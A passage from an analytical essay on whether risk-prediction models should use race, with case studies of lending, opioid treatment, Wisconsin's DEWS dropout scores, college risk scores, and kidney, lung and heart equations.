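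The label also counts patients who died, went to jail or had to leave for breaking a clinic's rules as not having discontinued prematurely, just like those who completed treatment. Some of the "false positives" were therefore people whose treatment had ended badly. If clinics expel patients of one race more readily, the labels would differ by race even if patients were equally willing to stay. A false positive may do little harm here, since it can bring a patient extra support, although Wang and colleagues warn of stigma and wasted resources.

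A second set of models predicted whether treatment would last more than 180 days. Black patients again had a higher false positive rate, 25% against 11% in the logistic regression with race and 20% against 12% without it. But in these models a high score means the patient is likely to stay. A clinic that offered help to likely dropouts would tend to prioritize Black patients under the first label and White patients under the second. Both labels can describe the records accurately, because a patient who drops out after seven months counts as both a premature discontinuation and a long stay. The choice of label could matter more to Black patients than the choice to include race.

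The researchers also tried methods that use race to reduce the gap. Reweighing gives more weight in training to people whose combination of race and outcome is rarer than it would be if race and outcome were unrelated. In the logistic regression, it reduced the gap in false positive rates to 1.4 points, while the share of correct predictions fell from 61.0% to 60.6%. Using race in training brought false positive rates much closer together than deleting it did. But reweighing, like other fairness rules, relies on the label being correct.

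### Mortgage decisions as the label

A mortgage experiment by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil-rights organization, found more favorable results for race-aware models. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) trained five types of model on federal records of mortgage applications from 2021. Adding race made almost no difference to the accuracy of logistic regression, nearest-neighbor models and naive Bayes, and slightly improved the accuracy of random forests. The effect on single decision trees varied widely from run to run but was usually positive.

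The researchers then simulated a lender that had $1 billion to lend and approved the applicants with the lowest predicted risk. Models that used race often denied fewer Black applicants than the same type of model without it. This seems to contradict the audit of personal loans, in which adding race reduced approvals for Black applicants.

The audit predicted repayment, whereas the mortgage study predicted whether a lender had approved or denied the application. Samad and colleagues therefore had to assume that all approved applicants would repay and all denied applicants would default. If lenders turned down creditworthy Black applicants, the simulation treats those denials as correct. Its results show that the effect of adding race depends on the type of model, but they are poor evidence about whether race helps a lender predict repayment. The audit is better evidence on that question,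 even though it covers only one platform.

### Arguments for including race

Adding race as a predictor raised the AUROC by only 0.001 or 0.002 in the lending and opioid studies. The simplest argument for a race-aware model is that more information makes predictions more accurate, but with gains this small, few developers would have a reason to include race if overall accuracy were all that mattered.

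Calibration is a reason to include race when the label is sound, whether or not the group in question benefits. A model that omits race or gender can be right on average and wrong for a particular group. In the lending audit, women paid too much for loans because the lender's model could not take account of their gender. Black borrowers paid less than their risk implied, so they benefited from the omission of race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue more generally that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalized groups and can leave every group worse off.

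The argument fails when the label is biased, as it was for the race-aware diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained on doctors' diagnoses. A developer who relies on calibration needs reason to believe the label is equally accurate for every group.

### Arguments for leaving race out

Many people object to race-aware models on the principle that two applicants with identical files should get the same score, which a race-blind model guarantees. Better data can't refute this principle, because it is a claim about what people owe each other. But Coots and colleagues describe a conflict in lending between ignoring race and offering similar prices to people who are similarly likely to repay. If the blind model is miscalibrated, a lender can't do both, whatever the law permits.

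Leaving race out of a model only partly protects it from racial bias in its label, although some argue that a model without race can't learn that bias. When the label overstates a group's risk, omitting race can reduce the distortion, and it also reduces squared error if the true gap is less than half the gap in the label. But the remaining predictors can still carry the bias, and omitting race gave little protection in the hospital cost model.

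A more practical suggestion is to find out what race stands in for and measure that. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) sets out a method for doing so, with lung function as its test case. The approach is attractive when the label is sound, since it can replace a crude category with facts about the individual. But it may not always be possible. Coots and colleagues suggest that access to informal financial support could explain part of the difference in default rates, but they don't know which factors would close the gap or whether a lender could collect data on them. When the label is biased, better measurements could even do harm. If insurance status or distance from a clinic replaced race in a model of medical costs, the model would use them to predict lower spending for people who have trouble getting care.

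None of these arguments justifies deleting race from the records. Coots and colleagues needed an estimate of each borrower's race to discover that a race-blind model was miscalibrated, and a lender without such estimates could not repeat the test.

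## Dropout models that use race

For eleven years, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction used a model to score middle-school students on their chance of finishing high school on time, with race as one of the predictors. The department wanted schools to help the students with the worst scores. Journalists later reported that the model raised far more false alarms about Black and Hispanic students than about White ones. Researchers using the scores and graduation records found that the model could also leave non-White students waiting longer for help than White students who were equally likely not to graduate on time. Both findings can be true of the same model, although they seem to conflict.

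### How Wisconsin scored its students

The department built the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to close a wide racial gap in graduation rates. In 2022, 94% of White students in the state graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The department had first asked, in 2011, for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, but Governor Scott Walker cut nearly $800 million in state funding for public schools, including that money. The department then began piloting DEWS in 2012. By early 2015 the system covered about 225,000 students in roughly 1,000 schools, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015).

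Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), who received both data and models from the department, give the fullest account of the model in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The model used more than 40 predictors. Seven yes-or-no columns recorded race, one for each category the state recognized. Other columns recorded sex, disability, family income (through eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch), attendance, suspensions, test scores and moves between schools. Others described the student's school cohort, including the percentage who were not White.

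Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. Because those results take years to arrive, the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, so even its newest examples were five years old. According to program notes from the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, software tried dozens of algorithms and kept the one that performed best. The final models were ensembles, which have no single coefficient for race.

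The score ran from 0 to 100, with a margin of error that was usually about 3 points. A student whose score plus margin fell below 78.5 was "high risk," which in practice meant a score below about 75.5. A student whose score minus margin was above 78.5 was "low risk," and everyone in between was "moderate." In a typical year, 11% of students got the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one. The department had chosen 78.5 early on to put a suitable number of students in each category, so the cutoff did not correspond to any particular level of need. High-school counselors, the main users, sorted incoming ninth-graders by label, and the state advised them to look at high-risk students first.

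Schools and families could easily have missed that race was involved. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists attendance, suspensions, moves and test scores, along with "a combination of student demographic attributes" that helps compare each student with similar ones. The Markup found that the department's guide for schools did not mention that race was a key input.

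### On-time graduation as a measure of need

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction said it wanted to find students "at risk of dropping out and in need of additional supports," but the label recorded only whether a student graduated within four years. Perdomo and colleagues describe the scores as a proxy for "the subjective notion of need for educational interventions."

Wisconsin's dropout warning system is designed to count a student who takes a fifth year the same as one who leaves at 16. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's leaflet *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* lists late graduates among the system's targets. Knowles (2013), who designed the system, reported in *Developing a Statewide Early Warning System* that early versions could identify more than 60% of dropouts and late graduates by the end of seventh grade.

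More seriously, the label misses students who graduate on time without having learned much. Wisconsin's gap between Black and White students in reading and math scores had been the widest of any state for more than a decade, and graduation rates can hide a gap like that. If schools in poorer cities pass more students who are struggling, on-time graduation will understate need there. The hospital researchers could check their cost label against blood tests, but Perdomo and colleagues had no comparable measure of need. Their figures, like The Markup's, therefore all measure accuracy against graduation itself.

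The scores did help predict on-time graduation. Among about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade, nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk and just under 70% of the high-risk students. The AUROC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 that the designer had estimated before the system had a track record. Because the low-risk category was so large, it still included, by these figures, roughly a third of the students who did not graduate on time.

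### The state's false alarms

The Markup reported that when DEWS predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The state's own validation test put the figure at 74%. This false discovery rate sounds worse than it is, because DEWS labels some students high-risk even when it predicts they will probably graduate. For example, a student with a 70% predicted chance of graduating falls below the cutoff of 78.5% and gets the high-risk label. If that score is exactly right, seven in ten such students will graduate, and each will count as a mistake. A perfectly calibrated model with this cutoff could have a false discovery rate of up to 78.5%.

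The reporter Todd Feathers told PBS Wisconsin that the department had accepted this tradeoff and was willing to flag many students who would graduate in order to catch more of those who would not. It is unclear why the state's 74% is higher than the rate of just under 70% that Perdomo and colleagues found for high-risk students. If the state counted both high-risk and moderate-risk labels as predictions of failure, the researchers' figures would give about 74 or 75%, but the match could be a coincidence.

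The racial comparison is harder to interpret. In a 2021 internal equity analysis, the department found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students, according to The Markup's main article on the system, *False Alarm*. The article describes this rate as the share of students predicted not to graduate who graduated anyway, which is again the false discovery rate.

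The numbers don't fit that description well. If 74% of all such predictions were wrong, and Black students had the highest rate of the three largest groups, then their rate was probably at least 74%. But only 71 to 75% of all Black students in Wisconsin were graduating on time in those years, so the Black students the model flagged would have been no more likely to miss on-time graduation than Black students in general. Perdomo and colleagues found instead that, among both White and non-White students, those with higher scores graduated more often.

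A false positive rate fits better, meaning the share of on-time graduates that the model had flagged. A 42-point gap would still be very large, since the model would have flagged at least 42% of the Black students who graduated on time. But Black students make up only about 9% of enrollment, so this is possible even though the state flagged few students overall.

The state's slides could settle the matter, but they are hard to find. *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)* (Feathers, 2021) is an October 2021 request to the department for validation studies of its models. The department sent Feathers its DEWS records through a private file-sharing service, and the request's public page has no files attached. It remains unclear how the analysis defined a false alarm, which grades it covered, and whether it counted a moderate-risk label as an alarm.

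### Equal risk, different places in line

The second finding is that DEWS scores underestimated the chance of graduating on time for all students, but more so for White students. Among White students with a score of about 35, 80% graduated on time. Non-White students had the same graduation rate at a score of about 60. A counselor who started with the lowest scores would therefore see these White students long before the non-White students, although both groups were equally likely to graduate on time. The pattern held across the whole range of scores. Low-income students and students with disabilities would also be seen later than their actual risk warranted.

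Perdomo and colleagues call the model's general pessimism "benign," because students with higher scores did graduate more often and schools cared mainly about how students ranked. That description holds within a group but not across groups, as the researchers explain. In one sense the model was more accurate for non-White students, whose scores were closer to their true chances. This accuracy put them at a disadvantage because the scores exaggerated other students' risk.

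A model that uses race should be able to avoid this kind of error because it can learn a separate average for each group. When the researchers trained new models on part of their data and tested them on the rest, the scores were close to calibrated for non-White students. The real system may have done worse because its training data was old and graduation rates can change over five to nine years, but the study does not establish the cause.

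How much harm the error did is also uncertain. The comparison pools students from the whole state, but a counselor ranks students within one school. If the scores were too pessimistic mainly in schools with few non-White students, the order within a mixed school could have been roughly right. The study also combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American students into one group, so it cannot show whether Black students were ranked further back than they should have been.

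### How both findings can be true

An invented example with two groups of 1,000 students shows how the false alarm gap can arise. The model flags 100 students in group A and 400 in group B. In both groups, 30% of flagged students and 3% of the others drop out, and everyone who doesn't drop out graduates on time. The last column differs only in that group A's scores are too pessimistic, so only 20 of its 100 flagged students drop out.

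| | Group A | Group B | Group A, scores too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, dropped out | 30 | 120 | 20 |
| Flagged, graduated | 70 | 280 | 80 |
| Not flagged, dropped out | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Not flagged, graduated | 873 | 582 | 873 |
| False discovery rate | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 7.4% | 32.5% | 8.4% |

In the first two columns, flagged students in both groups have the same 30% chance of dropping out. But among students who go on to graduate, those in B are more than four times as likely to be flagged as those in A, because the model flags many more students in B.

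The last column more closely resembles Wisconsin. Flagged students in A are now less likely to drop out than flagged students in B, so the model exaggerates their risk and gives them places they need less. Group B still has a much higher false positive rate. A journalist comparing graduates would therefore conclude that the model is too harsh on B, while a researcher comparing students with the same label would conclude that it is too harsh on A.

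The two complaints require opposite fixes. Correcting the pessimistic scores would take some students in A off the list, which would lower A's false positive rate and widen the gap with B's. If the program then gave their places to students in B, the gap would grow further. Closing the gap would require flagging fewer students in B, and some of the students removed would be at greater risk than students in A who stayed on the list.

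The better repair depends on what a school does with the label. If students labeled high-risk get tutoring or counseling, a false alarm wastes some money, but missing a student who needs help does more harm. In Racine, however, middle schools once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program that sent disruptive students to a separate classroom. A false alarm there could directly harm a student. Students who spoke to The Markup also found the label stigmatizing. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black high-school students, describe their shock at learning that the state used race to predict whether they would graduate.

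### Whether the label helped students graduate

With a 3-point margin, a student who scored 75.4 was labeled high risk, and one who scored 75.6 was labeled moderate risk. Students this close together would otherwise have nearly the same chance of graduating, so a difference in their graduation rates can be attributed to the label and whatever schools did because of it. Perdomo and colleagues used this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, on 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff, all in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

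The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The larger estimate fell by half, to 2.4 percentage points, when the comparison included students within two points of the cutoff instead of one. A real benefit of 5 percentage points would be worth having, since it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

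The Markup, which saw the results before publication, reported that DEWS "has had no effect" on students with the high-risk label. The study does not show this, since an effect of 10 points would also be compatible with the data. García Mathewson (2023) wrote more accurately in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the label may not have helped. The same interval limits the claim that labels hurt students by lowering teachers' expectations, because a loss of more than about 2 points is unlikely for the average student near the cutoff. For non-White students alone, the estimate was a gain of 1.8 points, with an interval from −7.0 to 10.7, which is too wide to rule out either real harm or a substantial benefit.

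The design also does not measure the effect of having the system at all, because students on both sides of the cutoff had scores and a counselor might help both. The result does not apply to students far below the cutoff, who may have needed help most.

A weak effect would not be surprising, because the state supplied scores but little help in acting on them. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. Seven years earlier, *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) had cited an unpublished study of middle-school principals, which found that the link between scores and interventions was weaker than it could have been. The paper also noted that the department had no rewards or sanctions to make schools act. How much districts use the scores is also uncertain. About two-thirds of districts logged in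 at least once a year, but only 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's survey reported using the scores.

Trials of other warning systems have had similar results. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that randomly assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools, with some 38,000 students in all, to adopt such a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the assigned schools, but suspensions and low grades were not. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. *Montana Early Warning System for dropout prevention* (Clausen et al., 2026) found that how intensively schools used Montana's scores depended partly on the vision of school officials and the value they saw in the system.

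### Scoring schools instead of students

Since individual scores had no proven benefit, Perdomo and colleagues asked whether schools needed them. They trained two new models on 80% of the students in their data and tested them on the rest. One model used everything known about each student. The other used only facts about the student's surroundings, such as the size and test scores of the school cohort, the district's spending and local incomes, so it gave everyone in the same school environment the same score.

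The state flagged 11% of students, so the researchers compared the 11% with the lowest scores under each model. In the group chosen by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen by the school-level model. Both rates were far below the state average of about 90%. Because the groups are the same size, an intervention that adds 5 points to anyone's chance of graduating would produce the same number of extra graduates in either one.

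That conclusion depends on help adding the same 5 points for everyone. Help might instead rescue a fixed share of those who would otherwise fail. For every 1,000 students, the full model's group has 390 who will not graduate on time, and the school-level group has 320. If a program rescues one in eight of them, about 49 more students graduate on time in the first group and 40 in the second. The researchers suggest that students in the school-level group could also be easier to help, because they have better attendance and test scores and are closer to graduating. The data can't show which of these possibilities is right.

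Perdomo and colleagues also say that facts about individual students add only slightly to accuracy, which seems to understate the gain. Adding them raised the AUROC by 0.082, or about 10%, many times what race alone added in the lending and opioid studies. Attendance, the most useful single item, reduced squared error by about 4%, compared with about 10% for all the facts together.

The student's own race contributed less than attendance, and the school-level model was close to calibrated for non-White students without it, probably because of segregation. A student's school and district reveal a good deal about the student's probable race, though far from everything. Using only such facts, the researchers could predict whether a student was White with a 17% error rate, compared with 25% for always guessing the more common answer. The school-level model also used the racial makeup of the cohort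 and the district, so it still relied on race, though it did not treat two classmates differently because of it.

An obvious drawback of a school-level score is that it ranks struggling students in successful districts as lower risk than everyone in a struggling district. For about 10% of the test students, the full model predicted less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school-level model did not flag them. The researchers reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff have more time to notice them.

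The two kinds of score also suit different decisions. A state dividing money among schools doesn't much need to rank individual children. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Over two-thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Smaller classes or more counselors there would reach many of the students at risk without labeling any of them, much as the department had proposed in 2011. But if a counselor has 300 new ninth-graders and time for 30, a model that gives all 300 the same score doesn't help the counselor choose among them. Perdomo and colleagues have shown that the state could choose which schools to help, but that doesn't quite replace what counselors did with DEWS.

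The argument also depends on Wisconsin's districts differing so much from one another, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places like New York City without further study. They kept the proposal in the version that appeared at a fairness conference two years later (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025).

### The designers' defense

Before systems like DEWS, many schools used checklists that flagged, for example, any student with poor attendance or a failing grade. Knowles, in *On Early Warning Systems in Education*, argues that many published checklists miss most future dropouts while flagging many students who will graduate. He also thinks they tend to find the obvious cases, whom teachers are already helping. A statistical model can combine many signs, find useful cutoffs in past records and express degrees of risk. *Of Needles and Haystacks*, his paper on the design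 of DEWS, adds that the system needed only data that schools already had to report.

Clune and Knowles report that the DEWS lists did not fully match the ones schools made, which is some evidence that DEWS identified students schools had not listed themselves. But neither the mismatch nor the graduation results show which lists were better. Knowles wrote that a warning system "alone will not improve outcomes for students," because it only gives schools more time to act.

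Feathers told PBS Wisconsin that some researchers still defend predictors like race because they improve accuracy. The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis "isn't racist" but "math that reflects our systems." She said the department needed tools like DEWS because the education system was systemically racist. The model did describe a real gap in graduation, but the department could have measured that gap, and sent money to close it, without using race to score each child. Miscalibration in scores that leave out race would be a sound reason to include it, but the department's published scores were miscalibrated by race even with it included.

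The department defended the label on more practical grounds, telling PBS Wisconsin that it regretted needing labels but that schools had to identify students to direct resources to them. This is a good reason to have some kind of list, but it would be a stronger defense of "high risk" if the label had reliably brought students those resources.

### The withdrawal of the scores

By September 2023 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, had criticized DEWS in a report on civil rights in schools. That month the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told García Mathewson that it was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. A few weeks later, it wrote to district administrators that DEWS scores would no longer be available from October 12. It also withdrew a companion system that predicted readiness for college and careers.

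In the letter, the department calls this a "pause" and says it wants to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students. It does not mention race, false alarms or the effect on graduation, so we can't tell which criticism mattered. The pause was still in place on August 25, 2026, when the state's dashboard page carried a notice that the department was evaluating the systems' future. Below the notice were instructions for finding scores that schools had been unable to see for almost three years. Schools have meanwhile gone back to local data. Local judgments may be better or worse than the model's, but nobody can audit them in the same way without a statewide record of which students each school chose.

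### Risk scores in colleges

Colleges use similar models, often bought from a vendor, to decide which students an adviser should contact. One vendor is EAB, an education company whose Navigate software calculates students' risk scores. In November 2020, Feathers asked a public university in Wisconsin for its students' scores by race and gender (*EAB aggregate risk data*, 2020). In March 2021, The Markup reported, based on records from several large public universities, that some of the models used race as a predictor and that Black students received high-risk scores far more often. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Black men were 3.9 times as likely as White men to receive a high-risk score, and Black women were 2.8 times as likely as White women.

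Like the false positive rates in Wisconsin, these ratios partly reflect real differences in how many students leave, so they don't show that the scores were wrong. Much depends on how advisers use the scores, and The Markup's main concern was that they might steer students with poor scores out of demanding subjects such as math and science. A student wrongly flagged as likely to drop out would then miss a degree that he or she could have earned. The label can also be wrong, since a student who transfers to a better college may look like a dropout in the first college's records.

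Race seems to add little to these models. In a 2021 paper, *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec used records of 93,457 students at a large US research university to predict who would leave after a year. They compared models with and without four attributes: gender, underrepresented minority status, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. Including the attributes made no difference to overall accuracy and improved the fairness measures only marginally. The models included either all four attributes or none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec concluded that including the attributes was preferable, but urged colleges to test the effect locally. With a benefit this small, a college worried about stigma could reasonably leave them out.

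Gándara and colleagues reported larger disparities in *Inside the Black Box* (2024). Their models predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree, using data from a national survey that followed people from high school. Among students who earned one, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students, compared with 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. Among those who did not, the models wrongly predicted success for 65% of White and 73% of Asian students, compared with 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students.

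Black and Hispanic students who would succeed are more often predicted to fail, while White and Asian students who would fail are more often predicted to succeed. As the invented example suggests, this pattern is to be expected when groups have different graduation rates and a model applies one cutoff to all of them, so the error rates alone can't show whether a given score meant the same chance of a degree in each group. The errors still matter to students. A college that offered support to students predicted to fail would miss most of the White and Asian students who go on to fail, and one that used the same predictions for admission would turn away a larger share of the Black and Hispanic applicants who would have succeeded.

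The case for using race is probably strongest when students first arrive, because the college knows little else about them. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) examined twelve years of records from a large US public university and found that predictions improved considerably by the end of the second year. Demographic facts and high-school results were among the best predictors at enrollment, but college grades soon became better ones. Detailed logs of students' online activity might give an earlier signal, though according to the paper they vary too much between courses and platforms for administrators to use easily. A college that can wait for first-term grades can base its help on how students are doing there, and has less reason to start with their race.

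## Race in medical risk equations

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity as a predictor, even though a doctor usually knows far more about a patient than a college knows about a new student. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces how medical societies have reconsidered these calculators since 2019, initially under pressure from medical students. By May 2026, societies had removed race from major equations for lung function, kidney function, heart risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean. Two societies kept it in calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because they thought the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

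### What race was taken to stand for

Some doctors treated race as a stand-in for biology. In the nineteenth century Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who defended slavery, measured lung capacity and reported a 20% "deficiency" in Black people. In the studies behind the kidney adjustment of the 1990s, Black people had more creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in their blood than their kidney function would predict. Researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, an explanation that *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* calls a conjecture.

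Race can also stand in for social conditions. Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer in the United States, and researchers attribute this to factors such as exposure to carcinogens and access to care. If a dataset lacks those factors, a model that includes race can partly account for them. A model can also use race to make up for poor data. For example, if one group's family histories are less complete, "no family history" is less reassuring for a patient in that group.

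How an equation should treat a difference between racial groups depends on which of these explanations is right. A kidney equation should adjust for a harmless difference in creatinine, but a lung equation should not adjust for damage from polluted air, because doctors would then treat the damage as normal. A model of cancer risk should reflect exposure to carcinogens because the exposure contributes to the risk.

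### The kidney equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys slow down. An estimate below 60 for at least three months counts as chronic kidney disease. In the United States, a patient whose estimate is 20 or below can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant.

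The older US equations had the form

estimated GFR = f(creatinine, age, sex) × m

where m was 1 for everyone except Black patients. For them it was about 1.21 in the MDRD equation, which dates from 1999, and 1.16 in the CKD-EPI equation of 2009, according to Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*. Take two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, for whom f comes to 18. The 2009 equation gave the non-Black patient an estimate of 18 and the Black patient 20.9, so only the non-Black patient could start waiting for a kidney. The Black patient had to get worse, until f fell to about 17.2.

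For the 2021 version of CKD-EPI, researchers refitted the 2009 equation to the same data without race. In Stanford's records, the new estimates were on average 10% lower for Black patients and 5% higher for everyone else. With those average changes, both patients in the example would get about 18.9 and qualify. But a non-Black patient whose 2009 estimate was 19.5 would now get about 20.5 and no longer qualify.

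The label here is close to the construct, unlike an arrest or a medical bill, because researchers had measured GFR in the people whose data they used. When tested against measured GFR, the 2021 equation underestimated it for Black patients and overestimated it for others. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, conclude that the older equations were largely accurate for both groups. They warn that underestimating Black patients' kidney function to get them more transplants could lead to overtreatment elsewhere, and would rather have policymakers debate transplant priorities openly.

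There are two good replies. First, the 1999 adjustment came from studies with few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Second, GFR may be the wrong target for some decisions. Black patients are at least three times as likely as White patients to progress to kidney failure. A doctor deciding whom to refer needs to know the risk of failure, and if Black patients' kidneys also decline faster from the same GFR, even a perfect estimate of today's GFR is not enough to predict it.

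The method of removing race also matters. Before 2021, many hospitals reported the non-Black value for everyone. Yap, Prysyazhnyuk and colleagues (2021), in *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR*, tried this on the records of 327 Black outpatients. It would have moved 72.6% of those with estimates between 45 and 59 into the next, more severe stage. At Stanford, the refitted equation moved 18% of Black patients' results to a more severe stage. The two groups of patients differed, but the size of the correction did too. Dropping the multiplier of 1.21 lowers every Black patient's estimate by more than 17%.

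Race-blind equations can also disagree with each other. *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population* (Diao, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) applied four GFR equations to the records of 1.9 million Israeli adults. The 2021 US equation classified 8.5% of them as having chronic kidney disease, compared with 9.4% for the 2009 version and 10.8% for a European equation that also leaves out race. But the equations predicted kidney failure within five years almost equally well, with AUROCs from 0.846 to 0.862. A risk equation that also used age, sex and the amount of protein in the urine improved the AUROC by an average of 0.044, far more than switching between GFR equations did.

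Doctors can also measure cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle. According to Coots and colleagues' review, an equation that uses cystatin C in place of race is approximately calibrated for both groups.

### Referrals and transplants after the change

Stanford Health Care switched to the 2021 equation in December 2021. Cusick and colleagues followed 547,194 adults from January 2019 to September 2023 and compared referrals and visits to kidney specialists after the switch with a projection of the earlier trend. For every 10,000 Black patients, doctors made an estimated 34 referrals per quarter with the new equation, compared with a projected 38 with the old one. The corresponding figures for visits were 188 and 189. Neither difference was statistically significant.

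The study can't rule out a moderate effect. Only 5% of the patients were Black, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in their referral rate ran from a 43% fall to a 23% rise. Most stage changes were between the two mildest stages, which probably prompt few referrals. The median wait to see a specialist after a referral also grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023.

The effect of the race adjustment was clearer in the allocation of scarce donor kidneys, where a rule tied waiting time to estimated kidney function. The US transplant network required race-blind estimates from July 2022. In January 2023 it told hospitals to look for Black candidates whose old results were above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. According to SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, hospitals then backdated these patients' waiting time to the date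 of the old result.

By June 2025, more than 21,000 Black candidates had received credit for lost time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off. The rate for other patients did not change significantly. Moving one patient up a list moves someone else down, so the change presumably set others back, but the effect was too small or too widely spread for the study to detect.

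Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Some had no old test results because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, suggests that some hospitals also had fewer resources to search old records. The study measured the effect of the credit, so it doesn't show how much the new equation has changed access for patients who joined the list later.

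### What counts as normal lungs

A spirometry test measures how much air a patient can blow out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The reference equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative published in 2012 also used race, with separate values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. The 2022 version, GLI-Global, leaves out race and weights the data so that each of the four groups counts equally. The American and European lung societies now recommend only GLI-Global.

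Suppose the 2012 equations expect 4.0 liters from a White patient and 3.4 from an otherwise identical Black patient, and both blow 3.0 liters. The White patient is at 75% of the expected value and the Black patient at 88%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi estimate that GLI-Global moves the expected value for Black adults 62% of the way from the 2012 value for Black patients to the one for White patients. In this example, the expected value for both patients becomes about 3.8 liters, which puts both at about 80%.

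Those values would be right if social and environmental harm caused 62% of the gap between Black and White people's lung function. An earlier study, also led by Adibi, attributed only 26% of the gap to social conditions. For Asian adults, the corresponding figures were 39% and 7%. The 62% and 39% result from weighting the four groups equally; nobody chose them. The 26% and 7% may be too low because a survey covers only the conditions included in its questions.

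Testing these equations is difficult because nobody can observe how well a sick person's lungs would work if that person were healthy. Researchers have instead checked how well the results predict symptoms, hospital visits and deaths, and have found GLI-Global about as good as the 2012 equations. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that predicting such outcomes well is weak evidence that an equation is accurate. They tested an absurd equation that sets the same normal amount of exhaled air for everyone, whatever their age or height. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, it predicted death within ten years with an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for the 2012 equations. This is probably because older people blow out less air and die sooner, so the score partly measured age.

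Removing race from lung function equations makes Black patients' lungs appear less healthy. This can lead to an earlier diagnosis, higher disability payments or priority for a lung transplant, but it can also disqualify someone from a job as a firefighter or from surgery for lung cancer. In 1978, US rules on cotton dust required employers to adjust for race to prevent discrimination against Black job applicants.

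### Heart risk and PREVENT

Doctors use heart-risk equations to decide who should take drugs such as statins, which lower cholesterol. From 2013, US guidelines recommended the pooled cohort equations, which used race. In March 2026, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology replaced them with the race-blind PREVENT equations, according to Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, an opinion piece by the physician LaShyra Nolen. PREVENT's developers used data from 6 million patients and added predictors such as kidney health and a measure of deprivation in the patient's zip code.

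Nolen writes that the science seems to have become more accurate once race was removed. PREVENT is weak evidence for that because its developers also made many other changes. The older equations relied on studies that enrolled patients from 1968 to 1990, and they overestimated risk in every racial group, partly because smoking has since declined and care has improved. PREVENT also has a better label because it includes heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The older equations did not predict heart failure, so they left out part of the risk that doctors wanted to know about.

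The new equations may reduce treatment among Black patients. A 2024 projection, which Coots and colleagues discuss, found that about 17 million US adults would lose eligibility for statins or blood-pressure drugs, with a larger share of Black adults than of White adults affected. Losing eligibility harms these people only if they needed the drugs. Many of them previously had inflated risk scores, and most are probably near the cutoff, where treatment has little net benefit. The projection predates the 2026 guideline, so actual prescribing may differ.

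### Better calibration, few changed decisions

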